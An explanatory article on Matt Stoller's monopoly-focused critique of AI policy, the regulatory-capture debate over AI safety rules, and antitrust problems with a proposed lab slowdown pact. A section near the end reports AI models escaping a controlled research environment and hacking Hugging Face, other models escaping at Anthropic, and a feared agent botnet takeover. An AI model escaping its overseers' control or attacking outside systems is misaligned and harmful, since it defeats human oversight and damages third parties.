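# Matt Stoller's argument that AI policy should focus on monopoly power rather than the safety agenda of AI companies

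## What does Matt Stoller argue about AI?

Matt Stoller is an American writer and policy advocate who focuses on monopoly. He holds that the main policy question about artificial intelligence (AI) is who controls the market and what that control lets them do. Much of the debate in Washington starts instead with dangers in the technology itself. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked lawmakers to prepare for these dangers, as have many researchers and campaigners with no stake in those companies. Some critics answer that such warnings suit the biggest companies whether or not they are true, because the resulting rules would be expensive to follow and would keep smaller rivals out. Stoller's work on market power contributes to this argument, although he has spelled out the charge about safety rules less fully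 than others have.

Stoller, a former congressional staffer whom Politico Magazine once called "Washington's Angriest Progressive", writes BIG, a newsletter on the politics of monopoly. He also hosts the podcast Organized Money with the journalist David Dayen, and has served as director of research at the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington group that campaigns for tougher enforcement against large companies. His book *Goliath: The 100-Year War Between Monopoly Power and Democracy* (2019) is a political history of how Americans restrained concentrated finance and industry in the first half of the twentieth century, and how both parties abandoned that effort from the 1970s onward.

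Stoller belongs to the antimonopoly movement, a loose group of writers, lawyers and officials who think concentrated corporate power threatens democracy as well as raising prices. Its members are also called neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who attacked the "curse of bigness" a century ago. They object to the test that has dominated American courts since the late 1970s, under which judges mainly ask whether a company's conduct raises prices or reduces output for consumers. This test works poorly for companies that give their main product away, which is one reason the movement has focused so much on Google and Facebook, and now on AI.

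### What antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law rests on the Sherman Act of 1890, and two of its sections matter here. Companies violate Section 1 when they agree with each other to restrain trade unreasonably. The classic example is rivals fixing a price. Courts condemn price fixing without asking whether the price was fair. They judge most other agreements case by case, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit. Whoever brings the case must prove an agreement, so a company acting alone cannot violate Section 1, and neither can rivals who simply watch each other and charge similar prices.

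Section 2 covers monopolization, which one company can commit by itself. It is legal to be big, and a company that wins its market with a better product may keep it and charge what it likes. A plaintiff has to show that the company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improperly excluding rivals, for instance by blocking the channels they would use to reach customers. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government block mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

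Stoller's complaints about Google mostly fall under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Section 1 becomes relevant when labs propose to act together. For example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether an agreement between rivals to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons is ordinary, lawful cooperation or needs special protection.

### "A business method, not a product"

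In *5 questions for Matt Stoller*, the Politico journalist Derek Robertson (2023) asked Stoller in December 2023 which technology was overhyped. Stoller named the blockchain. He said AI probably was not overhyped, but the policy discussion around it was. "AI is a business method, not a product," he wrote, comparing it to the wheel. Trains, cars, toys and factory machines all have wheels, but no regulator oversees wheels. Lawmakers instead, he argued, write rules for industries or rely on general legal ideas such as fraud and deception.

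Stoller therefore argued that anyone who wants to understand AI should look at particular markets. For AI in search, he pointed to the antitrust cases against Google, which would determine who could innovate and reach customers. For health care, he pointed to UnitedHealth Group, the insurer and medical conglomerate, and its unusual stores of data. For building large language models, the systems behind chatbots, he pointed to the market power of the chip designer Nvidia and to competition in cloud computing. In his view, treating "AI policy" as a separate subject was a way to avoid "the grubby work" of analyzing each sector.

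The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), who thank Stoller for helpful conversations, reached a related position the same year. They suggest that familiar worries about AI, such as bias and privacy, may result partly from market structure, meaning how many firms compete at each layer of an industry, who controls its inputs and how easily newcomers can enter. If a handful of companies supply everyone, a user who dislikes how one of them handles personal data has few alternatives.

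The wheel comparison works well for harms that depend on how AI is used. Lending law, for example, already applies to a lender that discriminates by algorithm. The comparison works less well for a hazard that is present in the model whatever it is used for, such as an ability to help make a weapon. Governments regulate some technologies directly, including aircraft and nuclear reactors, because the machines themselves are dangerous and an accident affects more than one customer's business. Whether AI is more like the wheel or a reactor is close to the center of the dispute between Stoller and people who press for AI safety rules, and the wheel comparison assumes an answer.

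### The essay on Google's Gemini

In January 2026 Stoller applied the method to Google in his BIG essay "Will Google Organize the World's Prices?" The title plays on Google's stated mission to organize the world's information. The essay is about Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them.

Stoller starts from the claim that data and distribution decide who wins in AI. A rival with a slightly better model must still persuade people to use it, and starts with no data about them. Google already has its search engine, the Chrome browser, the Android operating system, Gmail and YouTube, all of which let it put Gemini in front of people and record what they want. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and fellow critic of the technology giants, summarized Stoller's essay in Pluralistic's *Google's AI pricing plan* (2026) and listed the prospect of much more surveillance first among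 its themes.

Google has also paid Apple for years to make Google the default search engine on iPhones, including about $20 billion in 2022. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Gemini models would underlie Apple's AI features, including a new version of Siri. Stoller sees this as an extension of the earlier arrangement, with Google using its existing monopolies to acquire another in AI.

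In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act by maintaining its search monopoly, largely through payments for default placement. Thirteen months later, he barred exclusive contracts for both search and Gemini and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but he refused to make the company sell Chrome and let it keep paying for placement. Stoller considers this a failure of enforcement. Mehta, by contrast, thought that chatbots had given Google its first serious competition in years and that a court should be modest while the market was changing. If data and distribution matter as much as Stoller believes, the chatbot companies were never going to be an adequate substitute for a break-up, though Mehta's caution looks more reasonable if a better product can still pull users away from a default.

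Stoller's most original argument is about prices, which he illustrates with Nike and Reebok. Ordinarily, each company has to guess what the other will charge, and each can win customers by charging a little less. But if both rely on Google's assistant to decide what to offer a shopper, one system chooses both offers, and the companies could stop competing on price without ever communicating.

Some invented figures show why that matters. Suppose a pair of shoes costs either company $50 to make. If both charge $80, each sells 100 pairs and earns $3,000. If both charge $100, each sells 80 pairs and earns $4,000. But if only one drops to $80, it sells 150 pairs and earns $4,500, while its rival sells 20 and earns $1,000. So each has a reason to cut its price, and both end up at $80, even though both would earn more at $100. A single agent setting both prices compares the combined profits, which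 are $8,000 when both charge $100, $6,000 when both charge $80, and $5,500 when the prices differ. It picks $100 for both, so shoppers pay $20 more per pair and some go without.

Antitrust law does not fit this situation well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and two companies that separately sign up for the same shopping service may not have agreed on anything with each other. Courts have found conspiracies that ran through a go-between, as when Apple coordinated book publishers on e-book prices, but there was evidence that those publishers knew what the others were doing and wanted it. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, on a related theory in 2024 and settled the next year. High prices alone are not enough to prove a violation of Section 2.

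The same assistant could also raise prices for individual shoppers through price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer based on what that customer is willing to pay. This requires knowledge of the buyer but no coordination between Nike and Reebok. An assistant with access to someone's calendar might see that they have a race on Saturday and no time to shop around. Stoller and Dayen discussed the danger that month with the pricing expert Lindsay Owens in *The New Frontier in Price Discrimination*, an episode of their podcast Organized Money. The episode summary describes partnerships between Google and companies including Walmart, Visa and Mastercard, and a plan to use emails, photos, calendars and searches to help retailers personalize prices and steer people toward more expensive products. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect (2026), thought the whole podcast had been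 leading up to this episode.

Google publicly rejected Owens's account. It said that it forbids merchants to show higher prices on Google than on their own websites, and that its tool for personalized offers can only lower a price or add something such as free shipping. That answers the simplest version of the charge, but a retailer can still raise its list price for everybody and then give discounts selectively, so a shopper who gets none in effect pays a personal surcharge. Still, nothing in the partnerships shows that Google has coordinated the prices of rival brands, and Stoller says he is describing a worst case.

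The worst case also requires that shoppers have no better alternative. An assistant that worked for the buyer, comparing every seller in seconds, would push prices down and give Nike more reason to undercut Reebok than it has today. Stoller responds with the example of Foundem, a British price-comparison site that Shivaun and Adam Raff launched in 2006. Google's search filters almost immediately pushed it so far down the results that few people could find it, while Google promoted its own comparison service. The Raffs complained to the European Commission in 2009. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own service, and the European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024, by which time Foundem had closed. The precedent is strong because Foundem was exactly the kind of tool that would have protected shoppers, and the legal victory came years too late to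 help the company. But it does not establish that Google would go from demoting a comparison site to setting other companies' prices.

### Claims about technology as claims about power

Stoller tends to treat predictions about technology as proposals about who should be in charge. In the 1990s, utopian writers argued that the internet would by its nature disperse power, and that governments should therefore leave it alone. Instead, a few corporations came to dominate search, social media and online advertising. Stoller thinks the talk of inevitable liberation helped this happen by making political choices about the internet look like facts of engineering. In *Goliath*, he objects on similar grounds to an older claim by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who taught a generation of liberals that modern industry required giant corporations.

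His attack on the law professor Daniel Crane follows from this. In "Antitrust After the Coming Wave", a 2024 article in the *New York University Law Review*, Crane predicts that AI and related technologies will undermine the assumptions behind antitrust law. Markets are useful partly because prices show what people want and which producers are efficient. Crane expects AI systems to discover both without competition. He also expects these technologies to scale so easily that a few enormous firms will dominate, and he thinks AI will find ways around existing bans on collusion and exclusion. Stoller objects that Crane treats this future as inevitable, when governments can still decide whether it happens.

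Crane does not want governments to leave the largest companies alone. He expects regulation to take over from antitrust, as it did for railroads and electric utilities, and he imagines officials supervising the objectives that companies give their AI systems. He and Stoller mainly disagree about whether concentration is avoidable. History partly supports Stoller, since people have wrongly called the dominance of big firms natural before. But a pattern of self-serving predictions does not show that a given prediction is false. Knowing who benefits does not settle the factual questions of how much it costs to build a competitive AI model and whether that cost keeps rising.

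### Doubts about the money

Stoller is also suspicious of the AI companies' finances. In the Organized Money episode *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*, he and Dayen examined how companies such as Google and Meta were promising billions of dollars for data centers despite little AI revenue, using increasingly obscure financing. Their guests were Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, who wrote *Bubble or Nothing*, a paper on data center finance, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They also discussed credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay and that many people remember from the 2008 financial crisis.

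Stoller's argument about AI rests on a theory about the whole economy. He told Robertson that American strategy since the early 1980s had put finance ahead of making things, that finance had grown from a historical 2% of national output to roughly 7% to 9%, and that monopoly in key industries followed from that choice. He urged policymakers to ignore bankers, economists and chief executives and to "see them as the fools they are". His distrust extends to AI executives' predictions of how soon machines will replace office workers. An executive who is raising money has an incentive to predict that the product will do everyone's job.

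These doubts are in slight tension with the Gemini essay, because a company whose product can't cover its costs seems unlikely to gain control over the world's prices. The two positions are consistent if the weakness is mainly in companies with no other business to support them. Google can fund years of losses with search advertising revenue, and a crash that ruined its younger rivals would leave it with less competition.

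### What he has said about safety, and what he would do

Much of the argument over safety rules depends on two terms, regulatory capture and existential risk. Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry turns the rules or agencies meant to govern it to its own advantage. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so burdensome that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, refers to this risk when he writes that autonomous misbehavior by AI could, in extreme cases, "threaten humanity itself".

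Stoller has said little about these subjects. In the 2023 interview he dismisses AI as a topic for special legislation, and at one point he lists it with Israel, Ukraine and surveillance among the "shiny" distractions that keep older policymakers from addressing drug shortages and the decline of the domestic baby formula industry. His remark about the lack of a wheel regulator implies that he opposes a licensing agency for AI, which Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed to the Senate that May, but he did not mention licensing, extinction or Anthropic in the interview. He has argued at length about prices, search and finance, but he has made no comparable case that safety rules are a form of capture, an argument other writers have made more fully.

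Stoller spoke favorably of OpenAI in the interview. He said big companies only deploy technology that doesn't disrupt their existing business, which was why Google had invented modern AI but left OpenAI, a much smaller firm, to release it. By January 2026 he was describing Google as nearly untouchable. His forecast had changed, though his theory may not have, since a monopolist that controls access to customers can be slow to release a new product and still win. But the later view weakens his earlier hope that small, inventive firms would outcompete large ones without much help from the law.

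The help he proposes is drastic. In 2023 he wanted Congress to forbid any corporation to exceed $100 billion in market capitalization, the total value of its shares. He also called separating YouTube from the rest of Google a "simple" break-up that would free researchers stuck in meetings. Beyond that he would rely on antitrust cases and the ordinary law of each industry. Narechania and Sitaraman draw on a broader set of tools, including public options, in which government provides a service, and the utility-style rules that once governed railroads and telephone networks. Stoller's cap would be simple to administer, but it would now cover OpenAI, his example of the small innovator. Investors were valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion when he proposed the cap, but in October 2025 its employees sold shares at a price that put the company at $500 billion.

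## Do safety warnings and safety rules protect the largest AI companies?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation because it protects them from competition by burdening newcomers. Critics now apply his argument to AI safety rules more directly than Stoller has. Safety advocates, who press for rules on dangerous AI capabilities or loss of control, have replied to these critics.

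### How a rule could keep rivals out

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a safety law requires tests, documents and audits that cost any developer $5 million a year. A developer with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. The smaller developer might have to give up its profit or delay its next model.

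Big companies also help write the rules. Officials know less about advanced models than the people who build them, so they rely on company staff to explain which tests and thresholds make sense. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that large companies may want the law to match what they already do. They would then avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up.

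Licences are harsher on newcomers, because a company that is refused one can't enter the market however much money it has. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once decided which airlines could fly between American cities. In 40 years the board never approved a new major national airline. If frontier labs advised an AI licensing agency, they might gain similar influence over who could compete with them.

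Warnings could help the labs even without a law. If people come to think of advanced AI as something like a weapon, they may prefer to leave it with a few experienced companies. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting this, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Baker said Anthropic's vision was that only it and the U.S. government would decide who could use the most powerful systems. He based this on a secondhand account of a remark by Dario Amodei, which Anthropic denies Amodei made.

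Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported, he wrote, exempt developers with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. Under SB 53, a California law on frontier models that took effect in 2026, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption below that line would change the invented example as follows:

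| Developer's annual revenue | Share spent if the rule covers everyone | Share spent if the rule exempts developers under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The smallest developer now has a slight advantage over the giant. The exemption doesn't help a challenger with $600 million in revenue, which still pays a share of its revenue 83 times as large as the giant's. But a challenger of that size is probably trying to train a frontier model, which can cost $1 billion. $5 million is 0.5% of that. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs on that scale.

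Cost is therefore a weak objection to a law with a sensible exemption. The effect on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is more worrying. A startup that builds on one of these models may be exempt, but it still suffers if the law deters the original developer from releasing the model. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but whether a bill does that depends on its wording.

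### Critics who want different things

The charge of regulatory capture is popular on the American right. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar until 2026, has accused a "doomer industrial complex" of seeking regulatory capture through "fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

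Sacks mostly wants fewer rules. He wrote in August 2026 that any AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses, and that models would wait for approval while China ignored such limits. Kahn disagrees and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labor rules. Chains probably find those rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but the rules still leave the public better off. The comparison makes Kahn's case look a little stronger than it is, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But a few labs pulled ahead in the United States when there were almost no federal rules on frontier AI, so regulation can't be the main reason for their lead.

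Doctorow attacks the same companies from the left. He has long campaigned for break-ups and for rules that make dominant platforms easier to leave. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the labs' real fear is competition. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a lab that spends billions on a model may lose its best customers as soon as a rival releases a better one. He adds that Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind. The labs would be better off if they all agreed to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids such an agreement. Doctorow suspects that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could persuade the government to grant them an antitrust exemption.

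Doctorow's claim that customers can switch easily is hard to reconcile with Stoller's view that data and distribution decide who wins. Easy switching would make Google's advantages less secure than Stoller thinks. If Stoller is right about those advantages, however, Google at least has little need for safety rules to protect it.

The AI Now Institute makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's, arguing that companies talked about safety and then resisted binding rules. The companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation", but most of the safety work that followed was voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI worked with government safety institutes on how to test models. Concern about extinction also drew attention away from faulty and discriminatory systems already in use. AI Now wants governments to enforce existing laws against the companies and to pass new ones.

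Sacks is right only if safety rules are harsh enough to ruin small companies. AI Now complains that there are hardly any binding rules. A company could seek strict rules at one time and oppose them at another, but evidence that it blocked a strict law does not support the claim that it wanted one.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, accepts that AI poses long-term risks but objects to making hypothetical human-level or superhuman AI the sole focus of policy. Müller and Spielkamp set out this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, where they criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. If a 1% chance of extinction counts as a loss to everyone who might ever live, no present injustice can outweigh it. They think this reasoning suits AI companies, whose profits are safe if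 AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore pay for research on extinction and look responsible without changing what it sells.

That is a fair criticism of a company that only funds research, but it applies less well to binding rules, which can stop a company from selling something now. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. People also don't need to be longtermists to worry about extinction, because it would kill everyone alive today.

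### Two studies of capture

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to learn what capture of American AI policy would look like. They spoke with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They defined capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. This definition covers weak rules as well as the strict ones that Stigler had in mind.

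Most of the experts interviewed feared that companies would get weak rules or none. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important way for companies to influence policy. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. Most of the experts did not think American policy was already captured.

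One of the doubters reasoned that AI developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for judging whether an outcome was against the public interest. Their opinions are still useful for assessing the accusation of capture, because Wei and colleagues note that some of the loudest claims of it come from business figures who would benefit from having no regulation.

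In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, such as lobbying, private meetings and the hiring of former officials, then checked 100 news articles for them. They took 25 articles from a pool they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

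They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that served to justify capture, and they sorted these arguments into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. None of the 11 was a plea for stricter safety rules. The closest mechanism they list is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action, and this is much closer to AI Now's complaint than to Sacks's.

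The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from their own pool but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people labeled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, though they later settled their disagreements by discussion. Their definition of capture is also broad enough to include breaking copyright law, which a company can do without any influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether these mechanisms changed any regulation.

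Both studies suggest that regulatory capture more often involves weakening or avoiding rules. Neither tests what happens to competition after a safety law passes. A researcher would need to compare how many developers entered and left the market before and after the law, which will be difficult while such laws are so new.

### What the companies have lobbied for

Safety advocates often point to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest AI companies document and review the safety of a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI opposed it, fifteen months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Anthropic opposed an early version, then wrote that the benefits of an amended one "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. If big labs wanted strict safety laws to keep out smaller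 rivals, they should have liked a bill that targeted the largest companies and spared most of those rivals.

But a company can oppose a strict law and still want a mild one. As Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which was much weaker than SB 1047. That fits the former staffer's suggestion that companies like laws that match their existing practices. It also fits the explanation that Anthropic thought SB 1047 was badly drafted, and we can't tell from the endorsement alone which is right.

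The larger fight has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, and that spring Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on them. Safety groups including Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI joined child-safety campaigners and populist conservatives in opposing the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a five-year version, then backed out when LawAI's analysis suggested this version might not protect state rules on child safety as she intended. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

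Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits the safety groups but calls the vote a victory for opponents of the technology industry in general. It suggests that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Safety advocates won because they had allies with other concerns, so the win does not make them look like agents of a powerful industry.

Anthropic gave its critics better evidence in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). It would also have preempted much state law. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*,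 Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. To Hashim, it read as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft. He said the company supports preemption only in return for a very strong national standard, and that states would keep their rules on child protection, whistleblowers and common law liability. He also said Anthropic had taken the risk threshold from California law and would revise the language on preemption. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes AI risk very seriously, was unconvinced. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he argued that the government should be able to take down a model first and argue in court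 later. He also objected that the government would probably rely on information from an outside evaluator that the lab had picked.

A decent argument for preemption is that one national rule costs a small developer less than 50 different ones, but preemption is only worthwhile if the national rule is strong. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing. The episode supports the suspicion that a lab will shape safety law to suit itself. However, Anthropic stood to gain a lighter burden, which would not have kept smaller companies out.

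### Safety advocates who attack the labs

Many of the people who warn about AI have no lab to protect, including academics and people who run research institutes or campaign groups. Müller and Spielkamp reply that safety advocates have plenty of money and political access of their own. They cite a fellowship program run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The concern is reasonable, but the example shows only that safety advocates have influence, not that they use it to help the labs.

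Some people use safety warnings against the largest AI companies. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build technology that it calls dangerous, weakening its safety pledges and having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and they conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

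Prominent safety advocates now make the charge of regulatory capture themselves. The document's signers include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. These people distrust Anthropic for different reasons and would not agree on a law. But it is hard to describe safety advocacy as a service to the labs when so many advocates signed the document just before Anthropic raised more than $81 billion.

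### When a self-interested warning is true

A lab may profit from a safety warning that is also correct. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while it tightened monitoring and made it harder for models being tested to reach the internet. That summer, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter also reported that internal models had escaped at Anthropic.

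These incidents confirm one of safety advocates' warnings, that a developer can lose control of a model during testing and outsiders can be harmed as a result. The break-in at Hugging Face can't be dismissed as a story made up to impress regulators. But they don't show that AI is likely to cause human extinction, or establish which rules would have prevented the incidents. A law that exempted small developers would still have covered both companies.

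Officials who had treated the warnings as a sales tactic were already changing their minds. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at exploiting security flaws that the Trump administration began to discuss reviewing new models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked. The administration also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that critics fear a government could abuse such reviews, for example by refusing to approve models it considers "woke". The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time and had good reason to doubt the company's word, but it grew worried because of what the model could do.

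## Should AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies asked the U.S. government for an antitrust exemption so they could agree to slow AI development together. Antitrust law might otherwise forbid such an agreement between rivals. Critics could attack this request more directly than any safety law, because it concerned competition itself.

### Amodei's plan

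In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development.

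Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

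Amodei does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
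3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The antitrust problem is in the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant to reassure readers, but this would worry an antitrust lawyer, because competition is supposed to put a company's commercial advantage at risk.

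### What the companies asked for

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay called for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

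On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages. The alleged victims include people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an illegal agreement, and they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

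The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They may still struggle to prove an agreement, because executives can praise the same idea without committing their companies to anything. Much depends on whether the labs spent the weeks of joint work that Lehane described comparing methods for testing models or agreeing on when to train them.

The scope of the request is also in dispute. Amodei's waiver would have been narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would protect the agreement to slow down, while a waiver for conversations might protect engineers who share test results. Some senators were interested in the subject before Amodei published his essay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to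 add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. But the plaintiffs said in September that Congress had enacted no exemption.

The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", a moat being business slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a federal antitrust agency, similarly doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

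But the administration does not share Stoller's view of the market. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that concentration in AI did "not seem to be a problem" and that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening. He counted at least five frontier labs and welcomed the fact that they kept overtaking each other. An official who holds this view has good reason to reject a pact that would stop the labs from overtaking each other.

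### Why good motives don't settle the matter

When rivals agree to delay their products, customers get less than competition would have given them. Courts treat this as a restriction of output, much like an agreement to make fewer cars. They might not accept safety as a benefit that could justify the harm.

The main precedent is a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that clients would otherwise choose the cheapest engineer and end up with dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this defense because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was bad, and Congress had already decided in favor of competition. One of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November said the case might prevent courts from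 weighing AI safety against lost competition. The expert also worried that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement among AI labs to slow down would differ because it would delay the technology the labs consider dangerous, not a safeguard.

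### Three labs wait six months

Suppose three labs each plan to start a $1 billion training run in January and release the model in July. If they agree to start in July instead, the models will come out the following January.

The pact improves safety if the labs use the time well. Their researchers get six more months to study existing models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and to fix their monitoring before anything more capable exists. But the labs may keep improving their methods and buying chips in the meantime. The run that starts in July would then produce a stronger model than the January run would have, and the pact would have delayed AI progress by less than six months.

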